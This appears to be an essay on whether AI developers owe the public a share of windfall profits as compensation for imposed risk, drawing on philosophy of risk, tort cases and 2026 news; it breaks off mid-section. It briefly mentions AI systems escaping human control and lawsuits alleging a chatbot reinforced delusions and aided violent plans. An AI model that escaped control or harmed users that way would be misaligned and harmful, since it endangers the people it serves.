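# Compensation for Imposed Risk as a Ground for Sharing AI Windfalls

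## The claim, the risks and the basic terms

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that could do most of the work people now do. If one of them succeeds, its owners may collect a windfall, meaning profits so large that a firm could earn them only through an economically transformative advance in AI. Benefit-sharing is any arrangement that gives people outside a firm part of the gains from its AI, in cash, shares or services. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Donald Trump, the ChatGPT developer OpenAI and Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic, had all spoken in favor of some version of the idea.

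They gave different reasons. Trump talked of the public becoming "a partner" in a very rich industry, while Amodei was thinking of income support in case AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. Some philosophers offer another reason, based on risk. AI developers expose almost everyone to a chance of serious harm, and few of those people have agreed to it. If AI goes well, the developers grow rich, and on this view the people who bore the risk should share the gains.

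In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) give the example of a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If somebody builds superintelligence, a machine whose general abilities greatly exceed those of people, she shares the risk with everyone else. They argue that fairness therefore requires giving her a "commensurate" part of the benefits if things turn out well. They extend this idea to other activities as the Risk Compensation Principle.

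### The argument in three premises

The exposure premise is the factual claim that AI developers impose risks on other people. An imposed risk here is a chance of harm that one party's activity creates for others who have not agreed to bear it. The debt premise is the moral claim that whoever imposes a risk on others for his own gain owes them something for it. The payment premise is that a share of the gains can settle some or all of that debt. Anyone who accepts all three should conclude that developers who earn a windfall owe part of it to the people they put at risk.

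The words "for his own gain" matter because the motive for imposing a risk affects whether compensation seems due. A fire engine that runs a red light endangers pedestrians, but few people think the fire brigade owes them compensation, since it runs the light for the sake of people like them. A courier who runs the same light to fit in one more paid delivery has a weaker excuse. AI developers see themselves as somewhat like the fire brigade. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's founders telling prospective shareholders that they set up the company largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". They wrote that in a document offering shares for sale, so they also have a commercial motive, like the courier.

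The argument from collective knowledge is that companies trained AI on what generations of others wrote, drew and discovered, so the public has a claim on the proceeds even if the technology endangers nobody. The argument from luck is that nobody can tell beforehand who will win the race to advanced AI, so everyone has reason to agree now to share the prize, much as people buy insurance. The leading American bill of 2026, Sanders's plan for a public fund holding half the stock of large AI companies, rests mainly on collective knowledge. The findings of the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* trace the economic value of AI to "humanity's collective intelligence" and never claim that exposure to risk creates a debt. Sanders mentioned threats to jobs, privacy and mental health in his office's announcement of the bill, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion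 AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, but he offered them as reasons for public control of the companies.

### Three kinds of risk

The gravest risk is catastrophe, ranging from a single event with mass casualties to human extinction, whether because AI systems escape human control or because people use them destructively. Some of the plainest warnings come from developers. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, published on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), gave a figure above 10% within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic does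 not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). These figures are personal judgements that cannot be checked against past cases. They still matter to the debt premise, because a developer who believes them cannot claim to have imposed the risk unknowingly.

Anthropic had to publish a warning like this because American companies that offer shares to the public must disclose the risks to investors. An investor can read the warning and decline to buy, or buy and collect part of the profits if all goes well. The girl in Azerbaijan faces the same risk of being killed but has neither option.

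Everyone would be a victim of an extinction, so the victims would be easy to identify, but nobody would survive to collect compensation and no firm would survive to pay it. A smaller catastrophe would leave survivors and heirs with claims, but the firm responsible might be unable to pay them. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in the same prospectus that the harm from one catastrophic incident could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover.

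Workers who lose their jobs survive and can be identified, but the cause of their job loss is hard to establish. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), published for the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, lists 75,321 job cuts announced by US employers in November 2026, the most for that month since 2022. Employers attributed 28% of those cuts to AI, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026). From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of the total, according to the Chinese financial news report *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026).

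These figures all rely on employers' announced plans and stated reasons, and a firm may blame AI because that looks better than blaming weak sales. The labour data do not support such attributions, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Announced cuts for the first eleven months of 2026 were 41% below the year before, and unemployment was 4.1% in October. A laid-off insurance clerk is easy to find and pay, but it may be impossible to prove that AI took the job. People whom a firm never hires are harder to identify. CFi.CN notes research showing larger effects on workers early in their careers, but layoff counts leave out a graduate who would have got an entry-level post if the firm had not automated it.

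Social harm includes the damage AI may do to people's mental health and safety and to public life. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits as coordinated and partly identical in wording. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users "that many other AI products lack" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three suits that week for private plaintiffs, over the death of a 15-year-old and over injuries to mental health. Their claims, like the states', are allegations.

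If the plaintiffs are right, the victims in such cases can be identified, though some are dead and any money for them would go to their families. Other social harms have no identifiable set of victims. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that AI could "concentrate power and wealth" within and between countries. A citizen whose vote comes to count for less has lost something real, but she can't document a financial loss, and her neighbours have all lost the same thing.

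### Paying for exposure and paying for harm

Suppose a factory exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a 1-in-1,000 chance of an injury that costs $500,000. Each neighbour's expected loss, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is $500. The factory can pay every neighbour $500 now. This is compensation for exposure, which goes to everyone put at risk, whether or not harm follows. Alternatively, the factory can wait and pay $500,000 to each neighbour it injures. This is compensation for harm, which goes only to those the risk injures. Academics call these *ex ante* and *ex post* compensation. On average, the factory spends $500,000 either way.

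If one neighbour is injured, payment for exposure leaves that person $499,500 short and the other 999 $500 ahead. Payment for harm covers the injured neighbour's whole loss, and the other 999, who ran the same risk, get nothing. Payment for exposure costs the factory $500,000 however many neighbours are injured. If the injuries are independent of one another, payment for harm has about a 37% chance of costing it nothing, about a 37% chance of costing it $500,000, and about a 26% chance of costing it $1 million or more.

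The case changes if the danger is a single explosion, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, that would injure all the neighbours at once. Each neighbour faces the same odds as before and the same expected loss of $500. But the total bill for harm is now either nothing or $500 million, and a factory worth $20 million cannot pay the larger sum, so its promise to compensate the injured is nearly worthless. AI catastrophe resembles the explosion, whereas bad medical advice from a chatbot is closer to the scattered injuries. Neighbours who already had $500 each could use it to insure themselves against the explosion if they found a big enough insurer, but nobody can sell them insurance against extinction.

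Full compensation is payment that leaves a person no worse off than if the other party had never acted. Whether $500 is enough depends on whether we judge before or after the outcome is known. Beforehand, a neighbour who cares only about the average outcome is as well off with the risk and the money as with neither, but most people would want more than $500 to take a risk with half a million dollars at stake. Afterwards, an injured neighbour is clearly worse off, even if she thought the $500 was enough when she received it. Paying her $500,000 at that point is full compensation only if money can make up for the injury, as it can for a few years of lost wages but not for death.

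Consent is separate from payment. A neighbour consents when she understands the risk, is free to refuse it, and agrees. She may consent for nothing, because she likes having the factory's jobs nearby, and the factory may pay her without her consent by pushing a cheque through her door. If she would have accepted no less than $2,000, a $500 cheque compensates her for only part of the risk and overrides her refusal. A payment licenses a risk if imposing the risk would be wrong without the payment but is permissible with it. The cheque may license the risk, or it may only make imposing it less wrong. The factory could feasibly ask all 1,000 neighbours first, though one holdout could then stop it, but no AI developer could ask everyone on Earth.

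A share of an AI windfall does not fit neatly into either half of the factory example. Like the $500, it would go to everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not they were injured. But it would come late, and only if the company prospered, as if the factory's owner had offered the neighbours nothing now and a share of any future profits. A neighbour who thinks profits have a 50% chance would need a promise of $1,000 to match $500 today.

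### Where the five positions divide

Those who favour paying people for exposure to risk, including Bostrom and colleagues, accept all three premises without modification. They hold that the developer owes compensation once it takes the risk, and that a share of the windfall is one way to pay it.

Defenders of liability accept the exposure premise but revise the debt premise. They say a firm that profits from a dangerous activity owes money only when it injures someone, and only to the person it injured. A worker who keeps her job therefore has no claim. These defenders can accept profits as the source of the money, but they base the amount on the harm, regardless of the size of the windfall.

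Other writers accept all three premises but treat benefit-sharing as one of the terms on which people could reasonably accept a risk. On this view, a developer that intends to keep all the gains acts unfairly from the day it starts, whereas someone who favours payment for exposure might say only that the developer owes compensation.

The people who disagree most sharply with that view hold that no payment can justify a catastrophic gamble. They accept that developers impose the risk and that doing so wrongs the people exposed, but they reject the payment premise where the possible harm is death on a vast scale. Sharing the profits might still be better than keeping them, but in their view the gamble would be wrong even if everyone were paid.

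Finally, some people deny the debt premise and think developers owe no special payment. Almost everything anyone does puts somebody else at some risk, from driving to work to opening a shop across the road from a rival. If each such act created a debt, ordinary life would become unworkable, and the benefits most people get from other people's risky activities already roughly make up for the risks they bear. On this view, developers owe due care, obedience to the law and the same taxes as everyone else, and the case for making them share a windfall needs a different basis, such as need or collective knowledge.

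## The case for paying people for exposure to AI risk

The girl in Azerbaijan comes from a short passage on "risk externalities" in the paper by Bostrom and colleagues. An externality is a side effect that falls on people outside an activity, as factory smoke falls on the neighbours. Bostrom and colleagues hold that the arrival of superintelligence carries some existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They conclude that fairness entitles the girl to a share of the benefits, because every human would face this risk, with or without consent.

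They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should shift the views of people who start from different values, without defending a theory of fairness, so their conclusion is conditional. Anyone who gives fairness some weight should want AI development to provide "a reasonable degree of compensation or benefit-sharing" to everybody it puts at risk. That group includes at least all humans alive when the dangerous transition happens. Taken literally, it also includes the company's own engineers and shareholders, who accepted the risk knowingly and whose claim looks weaker than the girl's.

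Under the Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers should consider arranging compensation for anyone put at risk by another party's activity. The payment is for "the probabilistic harm they incur", which is roughly the expected loss in the factory example. Bostrom and colleagues add in a footnote that a careless version of the principle could discourage useful risk-taking.

Proponents think the principle of compensating people for imposed risk matters most where nobody could fully compensate the victim afterwards, because the victim is dead or the party responsible has neither the money nor the insurance to pay. Payment for exposure can avoid both problems because people can receive it before any harm occurs.

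Yet the girl would receive a share of the windfall only if AI has not killed her. The share can still compensate her for exposure, because a credible promise of money improves her prospects as soon as somebody makes it, just as a lottery ticket is worth something before the draw. A vague hope that the developers will be generous does not improve her prospects in this way.

### Whether exposure is itself a loss

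It is not obvious what the girl has lost if a developer builds superintelligence, the danger passes, and she grows old without ever learning of it. Philosophers study this question using cases of pure risk, in which the harm never comes and the person at risk never finds out. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, imagines a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. No bullet fires, and she never does it again. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, has a drunk driver narrowly miss a pedestrian who doesn't notice. Most people would say that the shooter and the driver did something wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether they did any harm.

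Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that exposing people to risk harms them. As Bowen sets out her argument, people want not to be at risk, and their lives go worse when somebody frustrates that desire. If Finkelstein is right, the claim that people should be paid for exposure to AI risk becomes much easier to defend, because even those who think firms should pay only for harm would have to agree that firms should pay everyone they expose.

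The legal philosophers Stephen Perry and John Oberdiek both reject Finkelstein's argument. Perry points out that people can want almost anything, including a risky life, so exposure would harm some people and not others. Counting only the desires a person would have if she knew all the facts doesn't help, because she would then know whether the gun was going to fire, and there would be no risk left for her to object to. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can answer this, since being well informed before the event may mean knowing the odds but not the result. He objects instead that we want to avoid risk because we want to avoid injury, so when no injury comes, the frustrated wish does us no further harm. Similarly, a man who wants snow so that he can ski gains nothing from a snowfall if he stays at home.

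Oberdiek argues that risk takes away safe options. Someone who hides a trap in a field reduces a walker's autonomy even if she happens to take another path, because she no longer has the option of stepping there safely. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, asks in what sense her autonomy is reduced once the risk has passed and her options are restored. Bowen adds that babies have no autonomy to lose, yet playing Russian roulette on a baby is plainly wrong. The trap is also an awkward analogy for extinction risk from AI. That risk covers the whole field, so it leaves the walker no safe path but also gives her no reason to choose one path over another.

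Fear is a real loss, but a scheme that paid for it would pay worried newspaper readers in London and give nothing to a girl who has never heard of AI. Another philosopher, Adriana Placani, argues that the harm is disrespect, since intentionally putting someone at risk without her consent can mean treating her as if she did not count. Bowen replies that exposing people to risk is disrespectful because we already have a duty not to do it, so the disrespect can't explain the duty.

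He also objects to every version of the idea that risk is harm. Suppose two people receive the same electric shock, a harm of 100 units, after one faced a 50% chance of it and the other a 25% chance. If risk is a harm in its own right, the first has suffered 150 units and the second 125, though their injuries are identical. Finkelstein answers that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk once it happens, leaving both at 100. This answer is less convincing than Bowen's objection, because it implies that the shock itself made the first person only 50 units worse off and the second 75, even though the shocks were identical.

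The case for payment does not depend on Finkelstein's view, however, because exposure to AI risk might create a claim to payment without being a harm. Bowen himself thinks that the roulette player's act matters morally even though it is harmless. The legal support is weaker. *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure* (Scheuerman 2024) reports that courts are divided over whether people can sue for a risk alone, and argues against allowing such suits.

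### A right not to be put at risk

*Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) gives the most developed account of this kind. It argues that each of us has a right that other people not impose risks of harm on us, a claim McCarthy calls the Risk Thesis. Somebody who bears a risk is "prospectively worse off" by the expected loss, so a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm counts the same as the certainty of a one-unit harm. On this account, the risk worsens the girl's prospects whether or not she knows about it, fears it or has plans that it might spoil. A developer may reply that AI hasn't worsened her prospects overall, because it also gives her a chance of new medicines and a higher income, and McCarthy's measure doesn't rule out that reply.

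McCarthy argues that a right against risk would not forbid everyday activities such as driving to the shops. Driving infringes the right, but infringing a right is sometimes permissible. For example, a man who will die without a small dose of a drug may take it from his neighbour's house while the neighbour is on holiday, but he must make it up to the neighbour afterwards. Whether an infringement is permissible depends on how much good it does and how heavily it burdens the person who holds the right. A Sunday drive imposes so little risk that the driver's pleasure is enough to justify it. But McCarthy thinks that in normal circumstances no amount of good could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent.

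Small risks can also add up. In another of McCarthy's examples, a man wants to get rid of a chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people each face a 1-in-a-million chance. McCarthy's intuition is that if the first is wrong, so is the second. He explains this by supposing that the rights of the million combine, though he admits that philosophers understand such combining poorly. On average, pouring the chemical into the river would kill one person, 100,000 times as many as dumping it in the pond. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction for eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

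McCarthy also holds that anyone who infringes a right must, other things being equal, compensate the person who holds it. Drivers would then seem to owe money to every pedestrian they pass. He avoids this result by accepting either of two forms of compensation. Under his Direct Payment Rule the driver pays for exposure, and under his Natural Lottery Rule she pays only for harm. A pedestrian with a reliable guarantee of full compensation is as well off if the car hits him as if it doesn't, so the guarantee compensates him for the risk. The ordinary practice of paying only the injured is then one way of paying everybody for exposure. He had already argued in *Liability and Risk* (McCarthy, 1996) that liability depends on imposing a risk, and criticised the standard view that it requires causing harm.

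He usually chooses the Natural Lottery Rule because it is far cheaper to run. For a 1-in-10,000 risk, paying everyone exposed would take 10,000 payments for every one made under the lottery rule. The people an activity has injured are also easier to find than everyone it has endangered, and the lottery rule doesn't require anyone to work out the probability of harm. But the rule depends on guaranteed compensation, and no company can guarantee to compensate people for their own extinction.

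Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, discuss a case of McCarthy's that raises the same difficulty on a small scale. Scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor named Jones to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If they wait to see whether she falls ill, no sum is likely to make up for her early death, but if they pay at once, they can give her whatever would have persuaded her to accept the small risk beforehand. The girl in Azerbaijan is in much the same position. One of McCarthy's objections to direct payment, the need to track down the people at risk, hardly applies to her, because everyone faces the risk of extinction. The trouble over probabilities remains, because a debt based on Amodei's range of 10% to 25% could be two and a half times as large at the top of the range as at the bottom, and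 many people would put the risk far below 10%.

Pollution offers a more practical model. In *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation*, Ferretti proposes that polluters pay a levy in advance to remedy the situation of everyone whose health they put at risk. She accepts that being at risk may not in itself reduce people's welfare, but argues that it worsens their prospects, since they are more likely to fall ill and their homes may lose value. The money should widen their opportunities again. Ferretti also argues that a levy is more practical than lawsuits or private contracts. A cancer patient can rarely prove which factory's fumes made him ill, and a factory can hardly negotiate with every household downwind. A levy avoids both problems, and because one agency collects it from a few large polluters, it also avoids much of the expense that worried McCarthy. AI developers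 are also few and large, but no existing agency could distribute the money to everyone on Earth.

Neither account allows a developer to impose whatever risk it likes as long as it pays. McCarthy thinks people must compensate for both permissible and impermissible infringements, so a developer could owe the girl money and still have had no right to endanger her.

### From a debt to a share of the profits

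If McCarthy is right, developers owe the girl compensation that depends on the size of the risk they impose on her. Bostrom and colleagues want her to have a portion of the benefits, which would depend on how much the developers make.

Suppose three developers each expose everyone on Earth to the same danger, which an ordinary person would have accepted $5,000 to face. The first developer goes bankrupt, the second makes $10 billion in profit and the third makes $10 trillion. Each owes every person $5,000. If they instead split 10% of their profits equally among the world's eight billion people, the first pays nothing, the second pays each person about 12 cents and the third pays each person $125. Now suppose a fourth developer halves the danger by testing its system for another year. It would owe each person roughly half as much, but its share would still be 10%. A fixed share of profits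 is a poor way to charge for risk, because a reckless developer that succeeds pays at the same rate as a careful one.

Bostrom and colleagues use both measures without choosing between them. "Probabilistic harm" suggests a debt, and a "commensurate portion of the benefits" suggests a share. A blog summary of their paper, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, keeps only the second idea, that people forced to take a risk should get part of "any reward gained". Bostrom and colleagues also give a reason for universal sharing that would hold even if AI had never endangered anybody. If AI made the world economy 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of world output would give everyone $40,000 a year, and it would be hard to justify refusing to help people when it costs so little.

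One reason to compensate people for risk with a share of profits is that developers have no other way to pay what they owe. At $5,000 a person, compensating eight billion people would cost $40 trillion, about half of world output in 2017. No company has that much before it succeeds, though one that succeeds might. The share is a form of payment, like the stock that creditors sometimes accept from a firm that can't repay its loans. But this reason only justifies sharing enough profit to clear the debt. A developer that had already paid everyone $5,000 in cash would owe no share. If a developer instead shared 10% of its profits and this came to $125 a person, it would still owe each person $4,875.

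Comparing the girl with the shareholders gives some support for paying her a share of the profits, since they profit from risking their savings while she gets nothing for the risk to her life. But shareholders get their return for supplying money that the company needed. The girl supplied nothing, and her danger is a by-product of the work. Even someone who uses another person's property doesn't usually owe a share of what he gains by it. The man who took his neighbour's drug must pay for the drug, but nobody thinks he also owes the neighbour a tenth of everything he earns in the extra years it lets him live.

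The best argument for giving the girl a share is based on what she would have agreed to if the developer had needed her permission. Handfield and Pisciotta's measure for Jones is similar, but it provides only enough compensation to secure consent. McCarthy mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's worry about how to divide the benefits of an exchange fairly. If the girl would accept $5,000 and the developer would pay up to $50,000, any price in between leaves both better off. Paying her $5,000 gives the developer the entire gain, while paying her $27,500 would split it equally. The developer can afford to offer more when it expects to make more, so her price rises with the profits, as a share does. A developer short of cash would probably offer her stock, as start-ups do with their employees. On this argument, she should receive at least enough to compensate her for the risk, and how much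 more she should receive depends partly on the expected profits.

The bargain is hypothetical, and it gives a person exposed to the risk this much only if she was entitled to refuse, so the argument depends on something like McCarthy's right against risk. The bargain is also hard to picture with eight billion people, since each could block the project and demand most of the gain, and some would have refused at any price.

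## The case for making those who profit pay for the harm

The bargain with the girl in Azerbaijan is imaginary, but courts regularly make companies pay for injuries under tort law, which lets an injured person claim money from whoever injured them. Usually the claimant must prove negligence, which means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for harm it caused even if it took due care. Enterprise liability, a modern version of strict liability, holds that those who run and profit from a risky activity should pay for the harm typical of it. Applied to AI, it would make developers pay the people their systems injure, even if no one could show that the developers had been careless.

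### From a flooded mine to an exploding bottle

The English case of Rylands v Fletcher, which ended in the House of Lords in 1868, is an early source of strict liability. A landowner filled a new reservoir, and the water broke into an old mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The landowner had to pay for the damage, even though only his contractors had been careless and he wasn't legally responsible for their mistakes. As the legal scholar George Fletcher (1972) recounts in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, one judge stressed that the landowner had brought on to his land, for his own purposes, something bound to "do mischief if it escape".

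In *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, Keating (2001) traces the modern idea to the workers' compensation acts that Britain and the United States passed around 1900. These acts made employers compensate workers hurt on the job even when nobody was at fault. In 1914 the law professor Jeremiah Smith reported the argument for them, which was that the owner had started the business for his own benefit and would keep any profit, so he should bear at least part of the damage. Smith saw that this reasoning could not be limited to employees. An outsider, such as the girl in Azerbaijan, has a better claim than a worker, because she never chose the danger and draws no wage from it.

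American courts extended the idea to consumer goods. *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944) arose after a bottle exploded in the hand of Gladys Escola, a California waitress. According to *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.: Strict Products Liability Unbound*, workers' compensation paid her $42.60, less than her medical bills and lost wages, so she sued the bottler and a jury awarded her $2,900. The California Supreme Court upheld the award, letting the jury infer negligence because sound bottles do not normally explode. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted manufacturers to be liable without proof of negligence. He argued that a manufacturer can foresee and prevent dangers that its customers can't. It can also insure against the injuries it doesn't prevent and spread the cost among the public, whereas one injury may be "an overwhelming misfortune" for the person who suffers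 it. His view became California law in 1963, and in 1969 the court extended it to bystanders, for much the same reason Smith had given.

In Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States (1968), Judge Henry Friendly added a different argument, that an enterprise should in fairness answer for the accidents characteristic of its activities. A drunk seaman returning from shore leave to a Coast Guard ship in a Brooklyn drydock had turned some wheels on the drydock wall. This flooded the tanks on one side, and the ship slid off its blocks. The trial court made the government pay because it thought the Coast Guard could prevent such accidents most cheaply. Friendly doubted that, because the drydock's owner could have put locks on the valves, as most modern drydocks did, and might have less reason to do so if the government always paid. He still made the government pay, on grounds of fairness.

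### Fairness, spreading and incentives

These cases rest on three reasons, which do not always support the same rule. Traynor relied on incentives and spreading losses, while Friendly relied on fairness even though he thought the incentives might favour the other side.

The incentive argument is fairly strong for AI. Courts deciding negligence cases ask whether a developer tested its system properly, and seldom whether it should have built the system at all. In an opinion Keating discusses, Judge Richard Posner noted that strict liability also gives a firm a reason to relocate a dangerous activity or do less of it. But he refused to apply it to a railway shipment of a toxic chemical, because he thought ordinary care made spills unlikely and rerouting around cities would cost too much. Nobody can yet say what ordinary care would be for a system more capable than its makers, so his reason for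 refusing is much weaker for advanced AI.

Spreading losses works well for scattered injuries like those from a chatbot's bad medical advice, because adding a few cents to each subscription can cover the cost. It fails for a catastrophe that hits customers, shareholders and insurers at once. It is also a poor reason for singling out developers, since tax-funded hospitals spread the cost of injuries even more widely.

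The fairness argument does single out those who profit from a risk. Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, gives the example of Iowa City, which saved money by leaving its water pipes in the ground until they burst. That may have been sensible, but each burst flooded someone's property while everyone else enjoyed cheaper water. In 1964 the Iowa Supreme Court made the city pay, without asking whether it had been negligent, so that water customers would bear the cost of a practice that benefited them. Keating defends such results with a social contract theory that weighs one person's freedom to act against another's security. A small addition to every water bill limits freedom very little, whereas a flood can ruin its victim.

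Keating's argument depends on the enterprise being able to spread the cost among those who benefit, so it too breaks down in a catastrophe.

One might object that strict liability only puts a price on harming people, so a rich company may injure anyone as long as it pays. Keating (2025), in *Reasonableness and Risk*, replies that strict liability concerns a "conditional wrong", meaning that the company does wrong if it injures people and fails to make good the injury. This is a reasonable account of repairable damage, such as a burst pipe, but it is less convincing for deaths, which no company can make good.

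### Risks that run one way

Under Fletcher's test, a victim can claim for an injury if it came from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" than any she imposed on the defendant. He calls such risks nonreciprocal. A pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who do not endanger him, so he owes them compensation if he crashes on them, however carefully he flew. Two pilots sharing the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so after a collision one can claim from the other only by proving negligence. The reservoir in Rylands created a nonreciprocal risk because it stood in mining country. Fletcher thinks the case would have come out the other way if the reservoir had stood among the dams and reservoirs of a textile district.

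Anthropic and OpenAI endanger the girl in Azerbaijan, and she does nothing that could endanger them in the same way, so she easily passes the test. Two developers racing each other are more like the two pilots. Companies that merely use AI agents fall somewhere in between. If most firms in a trade come to run agents that occasionally corrupt one another's records, the risk will be part of ordinary business, and a firm whose records were corrupted would have to show that the other firm had been careless. But building the most advanced systems is likely to remain the business of a few companies.

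Fletcher excuses a defendant who could not have known about the risk. Anthropic can hardly use that excuse for dangers it listed in its prospectus. Under his test, a developer also cannot answer a claim by pointing to the social value of AI, because he thinks a risk's usefulness does not affect the victim's right to recover. This is the most disputable part of his theory, because it treats a plane bringing medicine to a village the same as one carrying tourists over it, although only the first flight benefits the villagers.

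The test also applies only to injuries, so a family under the flight path has no claim for the thousands of planes that pass safely overhead.

### Owing money for doing the right thing

A developer may argue that building advanced AI is justified, perhaps because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. Even if that is true, the developer might still have to pay for the damage, as the Supreme Court of Minnesota's decision in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910) shows.

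In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm blew up. No tug would tow the ship away, and casting off would have been reckless. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing the ropes as they frayed, and the waves repeatedly threw it against the dock, doing $500 of damage. The court found that the crew had acted prudently. It still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. The judges compared the shipowner to a starving man who may take food without guilt but must pay for it when he can. If the storm had simply thrown a disabled ship against the dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing.

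Two judges dissented, calling the damage an inevitable accident and arguing that someone who builds a dock and contracts with shipowners to use it accepts the risk of storms. Their argument would not help an AI developer much, because people who have never dealt with the company have not accepted the risks it creates.

The court's reasoning doesn't apply perfectly to AI, because the crew could see that they were damaging the dock, whereas a developer takes a risk that may never injure anyone. A closer match would be a developer that keeps a system running to protect its revenue after learning that the system is injuring people.

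The shipowner paid for the damage to the dock and kept everything he had saved. The court did not ask what the ship was worth, and it gave the dock's owners no share of the ship's later earnings.

### Paying for a loss and giving up a gain

Enterprise liability makes those who profit from an activity pay for the harm it causes, but the amount they owe depends on the harm. Suppose a developer makes $10 trillion in profit and its systems do $2 billion of damage. It owes $2 billion and keeps the rest. If it makes the same profit and injures nobody, it owes nothing. If it does the same damage but makes no profit, it still owes $2 billion. The principle therefore supports compensation for harm but does not by itself entitle anyone to a share of a windfall.

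Courts sometimes take a defendant's gains, even when these exceed the claimant's loss. They mostly reserve this remedy, called disgorgement, for people who knowingly use what belongs to someone else or who betray a duty of loyalty, like a trustee who takes secret commissions. In Edwards v. Lee's Administrator, a 1936 Kentucky case, a man ran profitable tours of a cave that extended under his neighbour's land. The neighbour had no way into the cave and lost nothing by the tours, but the court awarded him a share of the net profits based on how much of the cave lay under his property. American copyright law also lets an owner claim an infringer's profits from the copied work. The collective-knowledge argument for sharing AI wealth resembles these cases more than the argument from risk does, although most of what humanity knows belongs to nobody in particular.

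In Atlantic Lottery Corp. v. Babstock (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a claim to a business's profits that was based only on the risk it had imposed. The claimants said that video lottery machines were inherently dangerous and addictive, and they asked for the operator's profits without trying to prove that the machines had harmed any particular player. The court held that negligence law protects people from suffering damage but gives them no right to be free from the prospect of damage, so a claimant who shows no damage has not shown a wrong that would entitle them to the profits. The decision binds only Canadian courts, but it is a direct legal answer to the claim that exposure to risk alone entitles people to share in a windfall. Someone who believes, like McCarthy, that people have a moral right against risk would have to argue that this law is wrong rather than claim to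 be applying it.

### What courts do about exposure without injury

Courts have made some exceptions for people exposed to toxic substances but, as Scheuerman noted, they disagree about how far these should go. The most practical exception is medical monitoring, which pays for tests to catch a disease early. In Ayers v. Jackson Township (1987), a New Jersey landfill had contaminated residents' well water. The state's highest court let them recover about $8.2 million for medical checks but refused to compensate them for the increased risk of illness. In 2005, Michigan's highest court refused to award even the cost of checks to people exposed to dioxin from a Dow chemical plant. In 1997, the US Supreme Court decided a suit by a railway pipefitter against his employer. He had breathed asbestos dust but had no symptoms, and the court denied him both damages for emotional distress and a lump sum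 for monitoring.

No medical test can detect a coming AI catastrophe, so the closest equivalent to medical monitoring would be funding for independent testing of AI systems. This would do the public some good but would not give people any cash.

Courts also limit claims for fear. In Potter v. Firestone (1993), California's highest court generally required people who feared cancer after toxic exposure to show that they would more likely than not develop it. It relaxed that requirement where the defendant had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% would fall well short of the usual standard.

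Claims for a lost chance come closer to compensating people for a probability. In Matsuyama v. Birnbaum (2008), a doctor in Massachusetts failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer when he had a 37.5% chance of survival. The man died, and the jury valued the full loss at $875,000. His family received 37.5% of that, $328,125. But courts have mainly used this method in medical cases where the patient has already suffered the harm, and they use it because nobody can prove whether better care would have saved him. It does not help a healthy person who has only been exposed to a risk.

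### Weil's proposal for disasters too large to pay for

If courts award compensation only for harm that has already happened, and no firm could pay for a catastrophe, liability gives developers little reason to guard against the worst outcomes. Weil, a law professor, tries to fix this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. His aim is to make developers careful, so he says little about what the public deserves for being put at risk. He criticizes current American law for making victims prove negligence in a summary of the paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

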